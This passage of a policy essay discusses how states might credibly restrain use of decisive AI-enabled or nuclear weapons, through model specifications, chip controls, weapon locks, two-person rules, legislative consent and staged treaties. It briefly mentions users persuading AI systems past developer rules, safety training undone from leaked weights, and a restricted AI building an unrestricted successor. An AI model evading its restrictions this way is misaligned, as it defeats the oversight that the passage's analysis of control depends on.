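Patell and Guest also propose restrictions on AI itself. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that describes how an AI system should behave. Governments could publish rules for changing that document and for using unrestricted versions. More ambitiously, developers could remove dangerous abilities, such as designing a decisive weapon, or train their systems never to use them. Controls built into chips might enforce some of these limits, although the technology could take several years to develop.

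Written principles would be a modest signal, because officials could change them. Turning them into a guarantee is much harder. Users have often persuaded AI systems to do things their developers forbade, and anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can cheaply undo some kinds of safety training. A rival would therefore need to know that the system in use was still the one it had checked. It would also need to know that no secret system existed, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

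Even a system that obeyed its restrictions might help build a successor that had none. Developers could require each system to pass its restrictions on, but they don't know how to make such a rule last reliably through many generations. Patell and Guest warn that the rule might also preserve bad principles or stop people from correcting a system that had gone wrong.

Another difficulty is that an AI system that won't design weapons may still make discoveries in physics or biology that people can turn into weapons. Blocking all such research would remove much of the benefit of powerful AI. These objections make it doubtful that a rival could treat any restriction on AI as a guarantee, though they don't rule out narrow limits.

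### Locks, second keys and legislatures

Leaders have more familiar tools for reassuring a rival about factions. Permissive action links are coded locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Two-person rules require two people to act together. Both reduce q, the chance that a faction will use the weapon.

If two officers each have an independent 10% chance of going rogue, the chance that both do is 1%. If they belong to the same faction, that chance may be close to 10%. The officers who seized Mukden in 1931 planned the operation together, so a rule requiring any two of them to agree would not have stopped them.

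| Arrangement | What it can prevent | What a rival can observe | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive action link | Use by someone without the code | Public descriptions, but not the codes or daily practice | The leadership has the code |
| Two-person rule | Use by one officer acting alone | Published rules and perhaps drills | Both officers belong to the faction |
| Second key held by another state | Use without that state's consent | The key holder sees its own key and guards | The owner bypasses the lock |
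| Legislative consent | Legal use by the leader alone | Laws, public debates and votes | The leader acts secretly or claims an exception |

Outsiders may struggle to learn even whether a lock is in use. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, said that in the 1970s the Air Force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force denied it.

A second key gives its holder much better evidence. From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted American Thor missiles that British and American officers could launch only together, but the two countries were allies. A rival with a key could also stop A from using the weapon in its own defence, so A would have a strong reason to build another one that didn't need the second key.

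Patell and Guest favour giving Congress a larger role in decisions to use force. American presidents have sometimes begun limited operations without its approval, citing their own powers under the Constitution. A law requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and generally to stop fighting within 60 days unless Congress approves, but it does not authorize them to start. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation for combat expected to last more than a week, but a decisive strike could be over in an hour. A president can also limit early notice of a covert operation to a few congressional leaders, or delay the notice.

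Foreign governments can read these laws, but they can't see what happens in secret briefings. Requiring a vote helps mainly because more people have to agree, and some may object in public. It doesn't guarantee restraint, since a legislature may be as aggressive as the president.

### Restraint in stages

A and B can also divide their restraint into steps, each taken only if the other side took its last one. If B cheats, A has risked only one step. Cheating becomes more tempting near the end, when there are fewer steps left to lose. Suppose A can gain 5 by cheating at any step, and each later step is worth 2 to it. A will continue with three steps still to come, because cheating would lose it 6, but will cheat with two to come, because it would then lose only 4. If B foresees this, it will stop earlier, which gives A a reason to cheat earlier too.

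Benefits that continue after the last stage, such as trade, can solve this problem if they are worth more than 5. But if the last stage requires A to surrender the decisive option itself, A might gain 100 by refusing, and the continuing benefits would have to be worth at least that much. A decisive option may also be hard to give up in stages, because a partial cut achieves little if what remains is still enough to win.

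When there are several rivals, a pledge can be written to take effect only once enough of them have joined, so that each can sign without having to stop alone. As with conditional pledges by AI developers, signing is weak evidence of the signer's type, but the pledge may still persuade states that are racing only out of fear.

If a treaty can take effect only after every dangerous rival ratifies it, any one of them can block it. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named countries, including every state that then had nuclear weapons, and it had still not taken effect when Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Without such a requirement, a treaty may bind only states that nobody feared. The treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons needed ratification by any 50 countries, and it took effect in 2021 with no nuclear-armed members.

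### Will powerful states tie their own hands?

Many of these proposals require a state to give up its freedom to change its mind. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states rarely do this when they promise to fight, because they fear that the promise will draw them into a war they don't want.

Reiter's main evidence comes from the United States during the Cold War. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 has left members some room to stay out of an ally's war, and that when Presidents Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy sent troops to Europe, their purpose was not to force the United States to fight if those troops were killed. Lyndon Johnson was an exception, because in 1964 he believed that an alliance obliged him to defend South Vietnam. Reiter finds no clear violations of these treaties, though loosely worded treaties are hard to violate.

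This evidence applies only indirectly to restraint, because Reiter limits his argument to commitments to go to war. A promise not to attack can't drag a country into an unwanted war, so leaders might accept tighter limits on their freedom to attack than on their freedom to stay out of a war. But they may worry about needing the weapon later. The 1963 test ban, the 1987 missile treaty and New START all allowed a member to withdraw, on three or six months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

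Reiter thinks states would rather sink costs than tie their hands, because sunk costs leave them free to choose later. In Patell and Guest's model, that freedom is why sunk costs fail to reassure a rival. If Reiter is right, the signals that powerful states are most willing to send would reveal the least to a rival about how those states would use a decisive option. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept escrow or automatic punishment today.

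A more modest arrangement with an exit clause may still be acceptable if B can protect itself during the notice period, as it might if A had taken its weapon apart and needed a year to rebuild it. If the weapon is ready to fire, a requirement to give six months' notice protects B only if A chooses to honor it.
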